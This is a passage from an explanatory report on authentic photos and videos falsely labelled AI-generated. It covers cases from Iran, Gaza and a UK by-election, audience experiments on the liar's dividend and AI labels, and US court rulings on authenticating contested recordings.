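A second photographer, Hamid Vakili, had also taken pictures of the same scene seconds later from a different position. anlen and Alimardani call this independent corroboration, which overstates their independence a little, since both men were shooting for the same agency, Parspix, and ABACA distributed their work. An ABACA credit alone doesn't guarantee that a picture is genuine, since the German broadcaster DW identified AI-generated pictures from Iran credited to SalamPix and ABACA. Still, someone faking the Niloofar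 Square photographs would have had to invent a consistent scene from two positions and produce convincing unedited versions within a day. The evidence for the pictures was available almost at once, but the specialists' assessment of the heatmaps appeared only on 17 March, 16 days after the strike.

In a second case, the tools were real but the person using them had applied them to the wrong thing. On 9 March The New York Times published a photograph of crowds in Tehran after the announcement that Mojtaba Khamenei would be Iran's new Supreme Leader. The same day, an X account called the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute called the picture "manufactured". It posted the results of error level analysis, a technique that saves a compressed picture again and measures how much each part changes:

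difference at each pixel = |value in the file − value after saving the file again|

An object pasted into a photograph may have been compressed more or less than its surroundings, so it can show up as a brighter or darker patch. But the account had analysed a screenshot of an Instagram post, including the app's buttons. Craig Silverman of the newsletter Indicator documented the mistake. A screenshot is a new file with its own compression pattern, which doesn't show whether the original photograph was authentic.

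The account also posted a "normal map" of the screenshot, a type of image used in 3D graphics to simulate how light falls on a surface. Making one from a flat photograph only turns changes in brightness into colours. Silverman calls this sort of display "forensic cosplay". The Times replied that the analysis "misrepresents standard image compression behavior", and PolitiFact also reported that the image was authentic. By then the thread had over 600,000 views, and its screenshots had spread widely among Iranians abroad.

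Properly used tools have also flagged genuine material. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) describes a video offered as evidence in a Georgian legal case against protesters. A detection tool flagged the video as AI because it had blurred sections and a red circle around an important area, which human experts recognised as ordinary editing. Relying on the tool alone would have helped the protesters, but the same mistake in a case about police violence could help the police. The chatbot Grok also gave false verdicts on contested footage during the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran, according to anlen and Alimardani.

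### AI-altered copies of real pictures

A week-long argument during an English by-election shows how an altered copy can discredit the original picture. Full Fact's *Row over ‘Jimmy Savile’ banner images in Makerfield by-election* (2026) describes a photograph that appeared to show people with campaign material for Rob Kenyon, the Reform UK candidate. A man beside them held a sign saying he would rather vote for Jimmy Savile, a notorious sex abuser, than for Labour. A second picture then circulated of the same man holding a banner with Kenyon's face on it.

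On Tuesday 16 June the Reform MP Lee Anderson shared the second picture, called it "the original" and mocked people who had believed the "fake version". Reform's North Liverpool branch shared it too, with a warning about "fake malicious AI communications". Their posts didn't cite a classifier or watermark checker. They didn't need one, because anyone who took the second picture for the original would conclude that somebody had added the Savile sign later.

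The second picture was the fake. Siwei Lyu, a media forensics expert at the University at Buffalo, examined both for Full Fact and concluded that someone had used AI to replace the banner. The edit had also blurred a logo on a nearby sign and garbled lettering in a window. He found no evidence that the first picture was fake. Full Fact found no watermark in it either, but said it had "struggled to directly verify" the picture. The Facebook account that seemed to have posted it was gone, and Full Fact couldn't reach anyone in the picture.

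On the Thursday evening Lilian Rogers, one of the councillors in the photograph, apologised for posing beside the sign. She said a resident had asked for a quick picture and she hadn't taken in what the sign implied. Her apology is better evidence than the forensics, because she had good reason to deny the picture was genuine if she could. Anderson had deleted his post within hours on the Tuesday, and Full Fact published its account on the Friday, but many posts defending the fake were still online. It isn't clear who made the fake, or whether Anderson knew what it was.

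People can also use altered copies to claim that a whole body of evidence is false. In April 2024 somebody used AI to add a third leg to an injured man in a photograph from Al Shifa Hospital in Gaza. People then circulated the altered version to argue that pictures of Palestinian victims were AI-generated. The investigator Tal Hagin traced it to the real photograph, but the altered version kept circulating. In July 2026 people used invented newspaper text against Mitch McConnell's photograph in much the same way.

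After Iran's violent crackdown on protesters in January 2026, an image of hundreds of bodies in Tehran's Kahrizak morgue spread widely and turned out to be AI-generated. Government supporters then used it to cast doubt on a real photograph from the same morgue, according to France 24's *How AI-generated images are being used to deny the massacre of protesters* (2026).

Some people who make or share such pictures sympathise with the victims. Misbar (2026), a fact-checking site, found that an Israeli Foreign Ministry account had posted an altered still from a genuine video of a protest in Hamadan, Iran. In the video, protesters stand in front of a water cannon, but in the altered still the cannon is spraying them. Tech Policy Press' *The Real Iranian Women Protesters Trump Made Look Synthetic* raises a similar concern about AI-enhanced pictures of women who really did protest. People who notice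 the enhancement may doubt the woman's story or even her existence.

### Has anyone forged a watermark to discredit a real recording?

There appears to be no public case of anyone forging an AI watermark onto a genuine recording to discredit it, although researchers have forged such watermarks in laboratories. Nobody has traced any of the disputed checker results from 2026, including those Full Fact investigated, to a forger.

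The lack of reports is weak evidence that nobody has forged a watermark to discredit a genuine recording, mainly because a successful forgery would be hard to recognise. If a detection tool found a watermark in a disputed photograph and nobody could produce the original, a fact-checker might reasonably report that the photograph was fake. The public record would then list the photograph as AI-generated, and the forger's victim would look like a hoaxer.

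Even if the photographer had the original, a mark on the circulating copy might have come from a harmless edit. Only the watermark's owner would have the key and records needed to investigate further. Public checking is also recent, so cases have had little time to emerge.

How informative the silence is depends on how often anyone would trace a forgery and report it. If that chance is d for each case, and N forgeries have occurred, then

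P(no public report) = (1 − d)ᴺ

assuming that the cases are independent. Suppose, purely for illustration, that d is 5 percent. Twenty forgeries would then leave no public report 36 percent of the time, and there would have to be nearly 60 before silence became a one-in-twenty event. If journalists could trace half of all forgeries, the chance of hearing nothing about even five would be only 3 percent. The true value of d is unknown, but with closed checkers and missing originals it is probably much nearer 5 percent than 50.

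A better reason to think that malicious forgery is still rare is that people have had little need of it. The Niloofar Square heatmaps spread without a working tool behind them, and the Ghanaian candidate needed only a denial. Someone can also get a genuine watermark onto a real photograph by making a trivial AI edit, without the skill that forgery takes. As watermark checkers become more familiar and trusted, though, a false result from one will be more useful to a forger than an unfamiliar heatmap.

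### How often people call real material AI

The human rights organisation WITNESS (2026) stated that about a third of the cases people submit to its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force involve authentic media that others have falsely labelled AI-generated. This is the best available figure, and it comes from a May 2026 submission to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. The Force, which WITNESS launched in March 2023, connects journalists, fact-checkers and rights groups with media forensics experts who analyse suspicious recordings.

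This does not mean that a third of disputed recordings are genuine, because the Force sees only what people send it. WITNESS's call for new members, *Expression of interest*, says that the Force takes "some of the most difficult deepfake cases and claims of deepfakes". GIJN, a network for investigative journalists, reported that about 40 experts analysed dozens of suspicious clips in the pilot, from which the Force chose six high-impact cases for deeper investigation. *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2025), WITNESS's report on what detection tools need to do, adds that some experts declined cases when the recording quality was too poor to give reliable results.

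This kind of selection can greatly change the share of genuine recordings. Suppose, with invented figures, that people are disputing 900 recordings, of which 100 are genuine and 800 are fake. Local fact-checkers can expose most of the fakes, so they send the Force only 10 percent of them, or 80. Genuine recordings are harder to settle, so they send 40 percent, or 40. A third of the Force's cases would then be genuine, compared with one in nine of all the disputed recordings. Selection could also lower the share, because a protester whose video strangers have called fake may not know anyone with access to the Force, and many genuine recordings would then never reach it.

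WITNESS also words the finding in different ways. A page about the submission refers to a third of "analyzed cases", which could be a smaller group than the cases people submitted. WITNESS's *IFRC World Disasters Report 2026* (2026) describes the third as examples of the liar's dividend or plausible deniability. But the submission includes false labels from "confused audiences" as well as political actors, and someone who honestly mistakes a real video for a fake isn't claiming a liar's dividend. WITNESS gives no total alongside the figure, so it is hard to tell how precise it is.

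Even with these problems, the figure shows that real recordings make up a substantial part of deepfake investigators' work. Wojciak and anlen go further, writing that the mislabelling of authentic content is growing even faster than AI manipulation. That matches their experience with the Force, but they give no yearly counts, and fact-checkers may have become more likely to refer such cases.

### How a newsroom authenticates a contested recording

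To verify the bystander's video of the police shooting, a newsroom would first look for the original file to compare with the circulating copy. anlen and Wojciak note that forensic tools also work best on high-resolution files close to the original, but investigators often receive much worse. In June 2025 the Force received a video of CCTV footage playing on a monitor, which showed a strike on Borhan Street in Tehran. Refilming the footage had removed its metadata and much of the fine detail that detectors rely on.

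The newsroom would also ask the bystander where she stood, what phone she used, what happened before and after the clip, and whether she or anyone else had edited it. Her answers may explain a watermark, and they give the reporter details to check against other evidence. Kouchari could explain the difference between his two versions because he still had both. The Makerfield photograph was harder to verify because nobody in it would answer questions until a councillor apologised in public.

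Sources in dangerous places may be unable to help verify a recording. anlen and Alimardani report that an internet shutdown cut Iran's connectivity to about 1 percent of its usual level after 28 February 2026. During the January crackdown, guards at checkpoints had searched phones and detained people carrying protest footage. Apps such as ProofMode and Tella can help somewhat by letting witnesses encrypt their recordings and control the identifying data attached to them.

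Reporters then try to establish the place and time. They can compare buildings, street signs and road markings with maps and earlier pictures, and check the weather and shadows against the claimed date. This works only if the recording shows something recognisable. During the January crackdown, people in Shiraz sent WITNESS photographs of blood on a pavement that showed only the ground, because raising the phone higher might have got them caught. Such pictures may be genuine but impossible to locate from their contents.

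A match on place and time is also less conclusive than it used to be. Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT's core assumptions. Here's how journalists should adapt* warns that AI tools make it easier to add or remove people and objects in otherwise authentic footage. A recognisable landmark may lend credibility to a clip whose most important detail is false. The article cites Israel's video of its strike on Evin Prison in Tehran as an example of a convincing fabrication that major newsrooms had validated. The prison and the strike were both real, so checks on the place and the event could not expose the video.

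Recordings of the same event by other people are especially valuable. France 24 defended the real Kahrizak photograph by verifying several videos from the morgue, some filmed in the courtyard where a woman in the photograph was standing. If a second witness had filmed the police shooting from across the street, an AI watermark on the first video would matter much less, provided the important moments matched. The newsroom would need to check that the second video came from someone else and was not an altered copy of the first.

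Forensic experts can add to this evidence if they have the right tools for the material. Wojciak and anlen point out that many detectors analyse faces, so they are of little use on footage of explosions, fires or night operations. Audio detectors perform poorly with noise, overlapping voices and languages missing from their training data. A linguist and native Spanish speaker studied the speech rhythms and grammar in a supposed recording of the former Bolivian president Evo Morales and helped confirm that it was authentic. Experts can also compare a disputed voice with known samples of the speaker, since AI detection does not rule out a human impersonator.

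Wojciak and anlen consider it far harder to show that a recording is genuine than to expose a fake. A single impossible detail, such as a third leg, can discredit a picture, but passing a test rules out only the kinds of fakery that the test can detect. So Full Fact reported finding no evidence against the first Makerfield photograph but did not declare it real on that basis. A newsroom can become very confident in a recording by combining the original file, a credible source and independent footage, but this may take days, while the accusation is already spreading.

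### Reporting a positive checker result

Full Fact's April 2026 article on the altered picture of the MP Sarah Pochin is a good example of how to report a watermark. Full Fact said that Gemini had found a SynthID mark and that this indicated the picture had been altered with Google's tools, but did not claim that AI had made the whole picture. It had also found the real photograph on Pochin's social media accounts, spotted nonsensical text on the leaflets in the altered version, and quoted a Reform official who confirmed that the picture was fake. This evidence would support the article's conclusion even if Gemini had mixed up two files, as Lead Stories later found it could.

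When a disputed recording may be genuine, a newsroom should name the tool it used, the date of the check and the copy it checked. If the tool is a chatbot, the newsroom should also keep the exact question and answer. If the checker reports that a file was "made or edited" with AI, the headline should not shorten this to "AI-generated". Reporters should also ask the source about edits and run the same check on the original, in a new chat if they use a chatbot.

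For the bystander's video, an accurate report might read: "Google's checker found a watermark in a copy posted on X, which means Google's AI may have made or edited some of it. The original file from the witness's phone has no detectable watermark and shows the same events." If the newsroom couldn't get the original, it should say so and explain that the watermark alone can't establish whether the shooting happened as the video shows.

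## Experiments on what audiences believe when true material is called fake

Readers decide for themselves whether to believe a disputed video, however carefully a newsroom words its report. Researchers study that decision by showing people true material, telling some of them that it is fake or AI-made, and comparing the groups' answers.

### The argument for a liar's dividend

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the liar's dividend in 2019. Their argument runs in three steps:

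1. The public learns that people can fake convincing video and audio.
2. This makes people doubt true recordings as well as false ones, because the same suspicion fits both.
3. Someone whom a true recording incriminates can then call it a fake and be more believable than before.

The liar's dividend therefore grows as campaigns to educate the public about deepfakes succeed. Chesney and Citron expected existing distrust of the news to add to it, and people who already favoured the accused to welcome the excuse.

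The third step is less secure than it looks, because a denial is weak evidence. Nearly everyone who faces an accusation denies it, whether or not the recording is real. For a viewer who weighs the denial correctly,

odds that the video is genuine = odds before × P(denial | genuine) / P(denial | fake)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a viewer is 90 percent sure the bystander's video of the police shooting is genuine, or odds of 9 to 1. If officers deny genuine videos 80 percent of the time and fake ones every time, a denial lowers the odds to 7.2 to 1, and the viewer should still be 88 percent sure. For the liar's dividend to be large, viewers would have to start out less sure, because they think fakes are common, or give denials more weight than they deserve.

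### Warnings and distrust of real video

Some experimental evidence supports the second step. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier studies in which warnings made viewers more sceptical of both deepfakes and authentic videos, because they couldn't reliably tell the two apart.

In another test, described in PsyPost's *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes even with prior warnings*, 78.4 percent of people who had received a warning still failed to identify the manipulated video. Participants were more likely to pick a genuine video as the deepfake than to pick the actual deepfake. This result is less striking than it sounds, because several of the videos were genuine and random guesses would often have landed on one. *Seeing Is Not Believing* (Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues, 2026) reports that realistic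 AI videos undermine confidence in authentic ones, so people may doubt genuine videos even without a warning.

### Denials of real scandals

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested the third step in five online experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. They used real scandals involving four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, who had made insensitive or embarrassing remarks, mostly about race, ethnicity, gender or identity. Participants either watched a short video clip of a scandal or read a text based on its transcript, and in the second experiment they then read about another scandal. In most of the experiments, participants then saw either no response from the politician or one of two denials written by the researchers. One denial stressed how hard it is to know what is true when so much information is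 false. The other blamed political opponents and called on supporters to rally.

Participants rated how far they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician. Schiff and colleagues combined the four answers and expressed the gain from a denial in standard deviations:

gain = (average support after a denial − average support after silence) / standard deviation

A gain of 0.2 would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile. Two of the experiments compared text with video, and the second of these repeated the first.

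| Scandal shown as | Date | Gain from stressing uncertainty | Gain from blaming opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | February 2021 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Text | November 2022 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Video | February 2021 | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video | November 2022 | Not significant | 0.14 |

Across all comparisons with silence, stressing uncertainty after a text report produced an average gain of 0.17, and blaming opponents produced 0.21. In the first experiment, 44 percent of people who read about a scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who saw a denial.

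When the evidence was a video, denial helped in only one of four comparisons. Schiff and colleagues suggest several reasons why the later result differed. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22 to 8 percent. The second experiment also took place just after the 2022 elections, when partisan feeling was high, and recruited people through a different company. The difference could also be due to chance. The first experiment had roughly 400 people in each video group, so it would have missed a true gain of 0.14 about half the time.

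The difference between the text and video results may also be partly due to how the politicians denied the story. In the text version they called it false and misleading, while in the video version they said the clip was a deepfake. The deepfake claim is harder to believe because somebody would have had to make the fake.

It is also unclear whether denials worked by changing what people thought had happened. Three experiments found no significant effect on belief in the scandal. In the last one, Schiff and colleagues also asked more directly whether the politician "really said" the words. After a text report, 44 percent of people who saw no response from the politician thought so, compared with 36 and 35 percent of those who read the two denials. Schiff and colleagues prefer the newer question because the older one was ambiguous, but the newer one has produced only one result.

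### A second test with video

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, suspected that Schiff and colleagues had underestimated the effect on video, partly because their participants found half of the clips somewhat familiar. In early 2024 they showed 182 German speakers, most of them students, a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians talking with slurred speech. They asked participants to imagine finding the clip on social media with a claim that the speaker was drunk. Participants then read an invented statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised.

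On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the Republican's leadership ability at 4.39 after the deepfake claim and 2.97 after the apology. They rated the Democrat's at 4.07 and 3.01. The gap is about one standard deviation, several times as large as any effect Schiff and colleagues found. The deepfake claim also made participants more inclined to think somebody had manipulated the video.

But everyone in this experiment who saw the clip also saw a response, so the experiment can't show whether the deepfake claim did better than silence would have. An apology confirms the accusation, and a politician who admits to having been drunk at work will look like a worse leader. Some or all of the gap could therefore come from the harm done by apologising. Schiff and colleagues compared the two responses for text, and the claim of misinformation beat an apology by only 0.10 standard deviations.

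Grohmann and colleagues also estimated that about a sixth of the gap arose because participants thought the video was fake. The rest must have another source, such as dislike of the admission. Still, participants who read the Republican's apology, in which he accepted that the footage was real, rated the footage at 4.09 on a scale where 4 meant undecided and 7 meant manipulated, which supports the researchers' broader worry about video.

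### A technical verdict behind the denial

The officer in the police shooting could go beyond a denial and post a screenshot of a checker that reports an AI watermark. In principle, this should persuade people much more than his word alone. Suppose a viewer believes that the checker flags half of all fakes and 5 percent of genuine videos. If she was 90 percent sure that the video was real, the screenshot should lower her odds from 9:1 to 0.9:1, leaving her only 47 percent sure. If someone forged the watermark, the 5 percent figure doesn't apply, but she has no way of knowing that.

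No published experiment appears to have compared a technical verdict with a politician's bare denial of the same recording. The closest is a Dutch experiment with 788 people, reported in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!* (Hameleers and Marquart, 2023). All participants watched a genuine video in which Frans Timmermans, then a senior European Union official, promoted the Union's climate plan. Some then read a bogus fact-check that either called the video a deepfake or said only that it contained inaccurate claims.

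Both versions made the video less credible. In a pilot with 108 people, its average rating on a seven-point scale was 4.37 with no fact-check, 3.84 after the accusation of inaccuracy and 3.78 after the deepfake accusation. Participants in the main experiment found the deepfake accusation less believable than the accusation of inaccuracy, yet it reduced the video's credibility about as much. An accuser may therefore be able to make a recording less credible without convincing people that it is fake. Neither version changed support for the climate plan.

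Hameleers and Marquart found that people who had seen the accusation still rated the video as less credible three days later. This result is weaker than it sounds because of the group they were compared with. Before the second survey, three groups had seen the video without an accusation, and two of them differed significantly in how they rated it. Only one of the three remained for comparison in the second survey, and it seems to have been the one that gave the higher ratings from the start.

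The bogus fact-check was also very different from a screenshot of a watermark result. It blamed the "climate lobby" for the supposed deepfake, so few readers would mistake it for the output of a neutral tool.

Evidence about machine verdicts comes from text. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) reports an experiment in which people saw a language model's judgments of political headlines. The model correctly identified 90 percent of the false headlines, but its judgments didn't significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, while fact-checks by humans did. When the model wrongly called a true headline false, people believed that headline less. So a machine's mistake can discredit something true even when its verdicts help little overall.

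A direct test would be simple to design. Researchers could show everyone the same genuine video and randomly add nothing, a denial, a checker's result, or both. The main obstacle is size. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups,

people needed in each group ≈ 16 / d²

Reliably detecting a difference of 0.2 would take 400 people per group, and detecting a difference of 0.1 would take 1,600. The German experiment had 91 people per response, so it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.42 or more.

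### "AI-generated" labels on true material

A platform's AI label, unlike an accusation of fakery, usually doesn't say that the content is false, but readers may trust the content less anyway. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label made headlines seem less accurate and made people less willing to share them, whether they were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. Höltervennhoff and colleagues describe the effect as small. In some conditions, Altay and Gilardi put the label on human-written headlines, and readers doubted these just as much as correctly labelled ones, according to The Decoder's *People distrust headlines labeled as AI-generated*.

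In the second experiment, Altay and Gilardi told some participants that "AI-generated" meant only that AI had improved a text's clarity and style, and told others that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article. Participants were sceptical when given the second definition or no definition, but not when given the first. Readers who see the label without a definition seem to assume that AI did everything, which explains much of the distrust.

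This is the best evidence on how people might read "AI-edited" as opposed to "AI-generated". It suggests that a label that accurately described a minor edit would do little harm, and that "made or edited with AI" might do more because readers have to guess which applies. But the labels were on headlines, and nobody appears to have compared "AI-edited" with "AI-generated" on the same genuine photograph. Höltervennhoff and colleagues mention an earlier study of wording in which people took "AI generated" and "AI manipulated" as descriptions of how content was made, but took "manipulated" and "deepfake" to mean that someone intended to mislead. People could plausibly read "edited" either way.

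Earlier work on images couldn't show how labels affect belief in true material. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, tested several labels and found that they generally reduced belief, but every image was both AI-generated and misleading. Höltervennhoff and colleagues therefore used four kinds of post, combining true or false claims with human-made or AI-generated images. They showed 24 posts to each of 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. One group saw no labels, one saw correct labels on all the AI images, and one saw labels that were wrong on a third of the posts.

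Labeling AI images slightly raised the share of false claims with those images that people correctly rejected, from 82.1 to 84.9 percent. But the two groups that saw labels were also less likely to believe true claims with AI images and more likely to believe false claims with ordinary photographs. They seem to have treated a label as a sign of falsehood and its absence as a sign of truth.

Overall, the labels made people slightly worse at judging claims. The researchers measured this with

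d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of true claims that a person accepts, F is the share of false claims that the person accepts, and z converts each share to a position on the normal curve. Someone who can't tell true from false scores zero. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, a very small loss that only just reached statistical significance.

The result most relevant to forged watermarks is inconclusive. When genuine photographs illustrated true claims, the group shown some wrong labels did about as well as the group shown correct ones. However, only two of the six photographs in that category had a false label, so a drop of 6 percentage points in belief in those two would have lowered the average across all six by only 2 points. The researchers suggest that there were too few cases to detect an effect.

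Of the participants who saw only correct labels, 48.9 percent still thought that some human-made images had been wrongly marked as AI. When asked which mistake was worse, 33.6 percent chose a missing label on an AI image and 17.4 percent chose a false label on a human-made one, while most of the rest thought them equally bad. Platforms that listen to their users may therefore worry more about unlabeled AI images than about real photographs labeled as AI.

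Other experiments, using text, have had conflicting results. In an experiment with 433 people, Lin and Zhang found that disclosing the use of AI lowered the credibility of correct posts about science and raised that of false ones. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which messages about public policy moved opinion by almost 10 percentage points, whether they were labelled as the work of an AI or of a human expert. The results may differ because the labels were attached to different kinds of material. An argument for paying student athletes is as good or bad whoever wrote it, but the credibility of a report or a photograph depends on its source, and that of a video of a shooting depends on it almost entirely.

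### Whether corrections restore belief

Schiff and colleagues tested a correction once, in their second experiment. Some participants read a denial that stressed uncertainty, followed by a fact-check that rejected it. The denial alone raised support by 0.08 standard deviations, which was only borderline significant, and the fact-check reduced that gain to almost nothing. This is encouraging, but such a small gain left little for a correction to remove. The study also presented the scandal as text, and participants saw the fact-check immediately after the denial, before anyone had repeated it.

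More is known about correcting real deepfakes. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an experiment with over 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands, some of whom watched a fake speech by the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi or the Dutch politician Sybrand Buma. Fact-checks reduced belief in the fakes but didn't undo the harm to the politicians' reputations. A false "AI" verdict could do similar damage. People might accept that the bystander's video is real and still think of her as the woman with the suspicious clip. That is a guess, since no published experiment seems to have tested what people believe after a false technical verdict on a genuine recording is withdrawn.

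### Partisanship and the limits of survey experiments

Sceptics can argue that deepfakes have changed very little, because people have always believed what suited their side. Hameleers and Marquart note that deceptive information is only a small part of what most people see, and that some scholars call the alarm about it a moral panic. Prior opinion does affect what people believe. *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024) reports an experiment with about 200 Americans in which Republicans found statements in deepfake videos more believable than Democrats or independents did. Party accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in people's ratings, and their prior view of President Biden for about 15 percent.

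The best evidence for the sceptics comes from Schiff and colleagues' third experiment, in which 2,996 people read a politician's claim that a story was misinformation, a plain denial or an apology. The claim of misinformation did better than the plain denial by 0.06 standard deviations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the two work about equally well, the politician may benefit from lying rather than from anything new in technology. Schiff and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but note that plain denials may also have become more effective now that people know about fakes. Their experiment can't separate the two explanations.

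Partisanship alone doesn't explain the results well. When politicians blamed their opponents for a text report, support rose by 0.28 standard deviations among people from their own party and by 0.17 among people from the other party. Party had a large effect on a politician's initial support but a smaller one on how much a denial added. In the Dutch experiment, the bogus fact-check did the most damage among people who thought climate change was urgent, who were also the most likely to agree with the video.

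Real scandals differ from these experiments in ways that could make a denial more or less effective. Participants saw the accusation and a single denial within minutes of each other, and answered questions about politicians who no longer held office. Schiff and colleagues chose former politicians to avoid influencing real votes. A serving politician has allies who repeat the denial for weeks, which might make it more effective, but voters also know much more about that politician and may be harder to move. Most of the scandals in the experiments involved offensive remarks, and people may be less willing to excuse a killing.

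The findings on video are also getting old, since Schiff and colleagues collected their last answers in November 2022, before most people had access to tools that make convincing video. Anyone who uses these results to argue that video is safe from false denials assumes that audiences still trust it as much as they did then. The experiments also leave out how denials and corrections reach people, which may be where partisanship matters most. Participants were shown the denial whatever their politics, but outside a survey, people's politics help determine whether they see a false "AI" verdict, who passes it on to them, and whether they ever see the correction.

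## How courts authenticate contested recordings

People who see the bystander's video online can dismiss it without giving a reason. In court, the party offering a recording has to give evidence that it is genuine, and a judge can demand evidence from the party that calls it fake. Suppose the family of the man in the video sues the officer who shot him. The family wants the jury to see the video, and the officer's lawyer has a printout showing that a public checker found an AI watermark in it.

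### The threshold for showing a jury a recording

The family must first authenticate the video, which means showing that it is what they say it is. Rule 901(a) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, which most states follow closely, requires only evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that the item is genuine. Capra (2024), a law professor and the reporter to the committee that drafts the federal rules, calls these standards "mild" and worries that a deepfake could meet them.

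They are mild because the judge only screens the evidence. Under Rule 104(b), the judge asks whether a reasonable jury could find the video genuine, and the jury then decides whether it is. Most other questions of admissibility fall under Rule 104(a), which requires the judge to make the finding personally:

Rule 104(b): admit if a reasonable jury could find that P(genuine) > 0.5

Rule 104(a): admit only if the judge finds that P(genuine) > 0.5

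A judge who thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a video is genuine should still admit it under Rule 104(b) if reasonable jurors could find it genuine, whereas Rule 104(a) would require her to exclude it.

The bystander can authenticate her video by testifying that she filmed it and that it shows what she saw. If she can't testify, a shopkeeper might recognise the street, the patrol car and the man's clothes. A chain of custody, a record of everyone who held the file, helps rule out a swap. Metadata can support the claimed time and place, though anyone can rewrite it. If the family's lawyer copies the file from the phone and computes its hash that day, a matching hash at trial proves that nobody has changed the copy since, but not that the file was unaltered before then.

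Rules 902(13) and 902(14), in force since 2017, let a qualified person certify some technical facts in writing instead of coming to court. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates, such as a security camera's log. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device, which the certifier usually verifies by comparing hashes. A certificate would save the family the cost of a technical witness on points that nobody seriously disputes.

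Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) reports that, as three scholars at Florida State point out, the rules rest on an unstated assumption that judges and jurors can tell genuine media from synthetic media well enough for the process to work. That assumption looks doubtful for video, because the volunteers tested by Liu and colleagues often took real clips for fakes. Unlike those volunteers, however, jurors also hear witnesses.

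### How judges have handled deepfake claims

In the best-known early dispute, *Huang v. Tesla* (2023), a family suing over a fatal crash asked Tesla to admit that a video of Elon Musk discussing the safety of its Autopilot system was authentic. Tesla refused, arguing that Musk's fame made him a likely target for deepfakes, though there was no evidence that the video was fake. Mitchell, writing for a Berkeley law journal's blog, recounts that the court rebuked the company and feared that every famous person could use the same excuse. According to Purdue Global Law School, the judge found the argument "deeply troubling". She proposed that Musk answer questions under oath about what he had said, which was sensible because he was available to testify.

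Lawyers for Guy Reffitt and Joshua Doolin, two men charged over the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, suggested that footage of their clients might be AI-made or manipulated. Courts convicted both men. So many people and security cameras had filmed the attack that a vague challenge to one clip was unlikely to succeed.

By 2026, two state supreme courts had taken opposite approaches to recordings with less supporting evidence. In Iowa, a woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. Brown (2026), in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*, explains that police never found the device that made it and couldn't trace its digital history. But the woman recognised her bedroom, her clothing and the distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand. In *State v. Amyda*, the Iowa Supreme Court held that this was enough. The defence had pointed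 to well-known deepfakes but had no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video.

New York's highest court was much stricter in *Matter of M.S.*, a family court case about videos that appeared to show an adult sexually abusing a child. Capra reviews the ruling in an April 2026 memo for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules. The judges held four to three that nobody had properly authenticated the videos. The majority noted that a person who had possessed the videos was technically skilled. It gave little weight to how accurately they showed the furniture and rooms, because a forger can start with real footage of a real place. The dissenters objected that anyone could now claim a video was a deepfake without evidence and leave the other side to disprove it.

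Both courts have a point. Matching details are weak evidence that a video is genuine if a forger could have worked from real footage, as the video of the Evin Prison strike showed. But the New York approach makes even an unsupported accusation of forgery hard to answer. If the bystander had died before trial and the family had only a shopkeeper who recognised the street, an Iowa court would probably admit her video, while a New York court might well exclude it. If she testified, the two states' courts should differ much less.

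Lower courts have varied too. In *DeMissie v. Ford*, a man suing a Las Vegas casino alleged that somebody had inserted speech into security and police footage, and he pointed to a 2.44-second jolt. The casino's side submitted a forensic analyst's report, the police submitted a declaration, and the judge watched the footage before rejecting the claim. In *United States v. Martinez*, a federal court in California refused a defendant's request to inspect wiretap equipment but let him tell the jury that the recordings were fake. In *Burnley v. Valentin*, a Virginia court held a hearing on a disputed phone call and accepted testimony from someone who knew the speaker's voice. Capra comments in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules memo that a deepfake can fool that kind of witness.

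Sometimes the accusation is correct. In *Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield* (2025), a California judge compared two supposed witness videos with a third video of the same woman. The speaker in the first two was monotone and robotic, and her mouth didn't match her words. The judge dismissed the lawsuit as a sanction. Capra considers these among the worst deepfakes ever made, so the case reveals little about what judges could catch unaided. The judge also suspected other exhibits, but wrote that the court lacked the "time, funding, or technical expertise" to examine them.

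The closest case to that of the reporter who cleaned up the bystander's clip is *Washington v. Puloka* (2024), a Washington state murder trial in which the defence offered a phone video that an expert had sharpened with AI software. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reports that the judge excluded the enhanced version because it showed what the AI model predicted should be there instead of what had happened, and because it might dominate the jury's attention. The ruling did not concern the original recording. A family with both the bystander's original and the reporter's cleaner copy should therefore offer the original, even if the shooting is harder to see in it.

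No published ruling appears to have depended on a watermark or an AI classifier's result. In U.S. Courts (2026), a packet of testimony on the proposed rules, one witness reports searching the case law that January and finding no attempt to offer a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert. Public watermark checking is recent and most lawsuits settle, so the first ruling may take some time.

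### The burden that Rule 901(c) would impose

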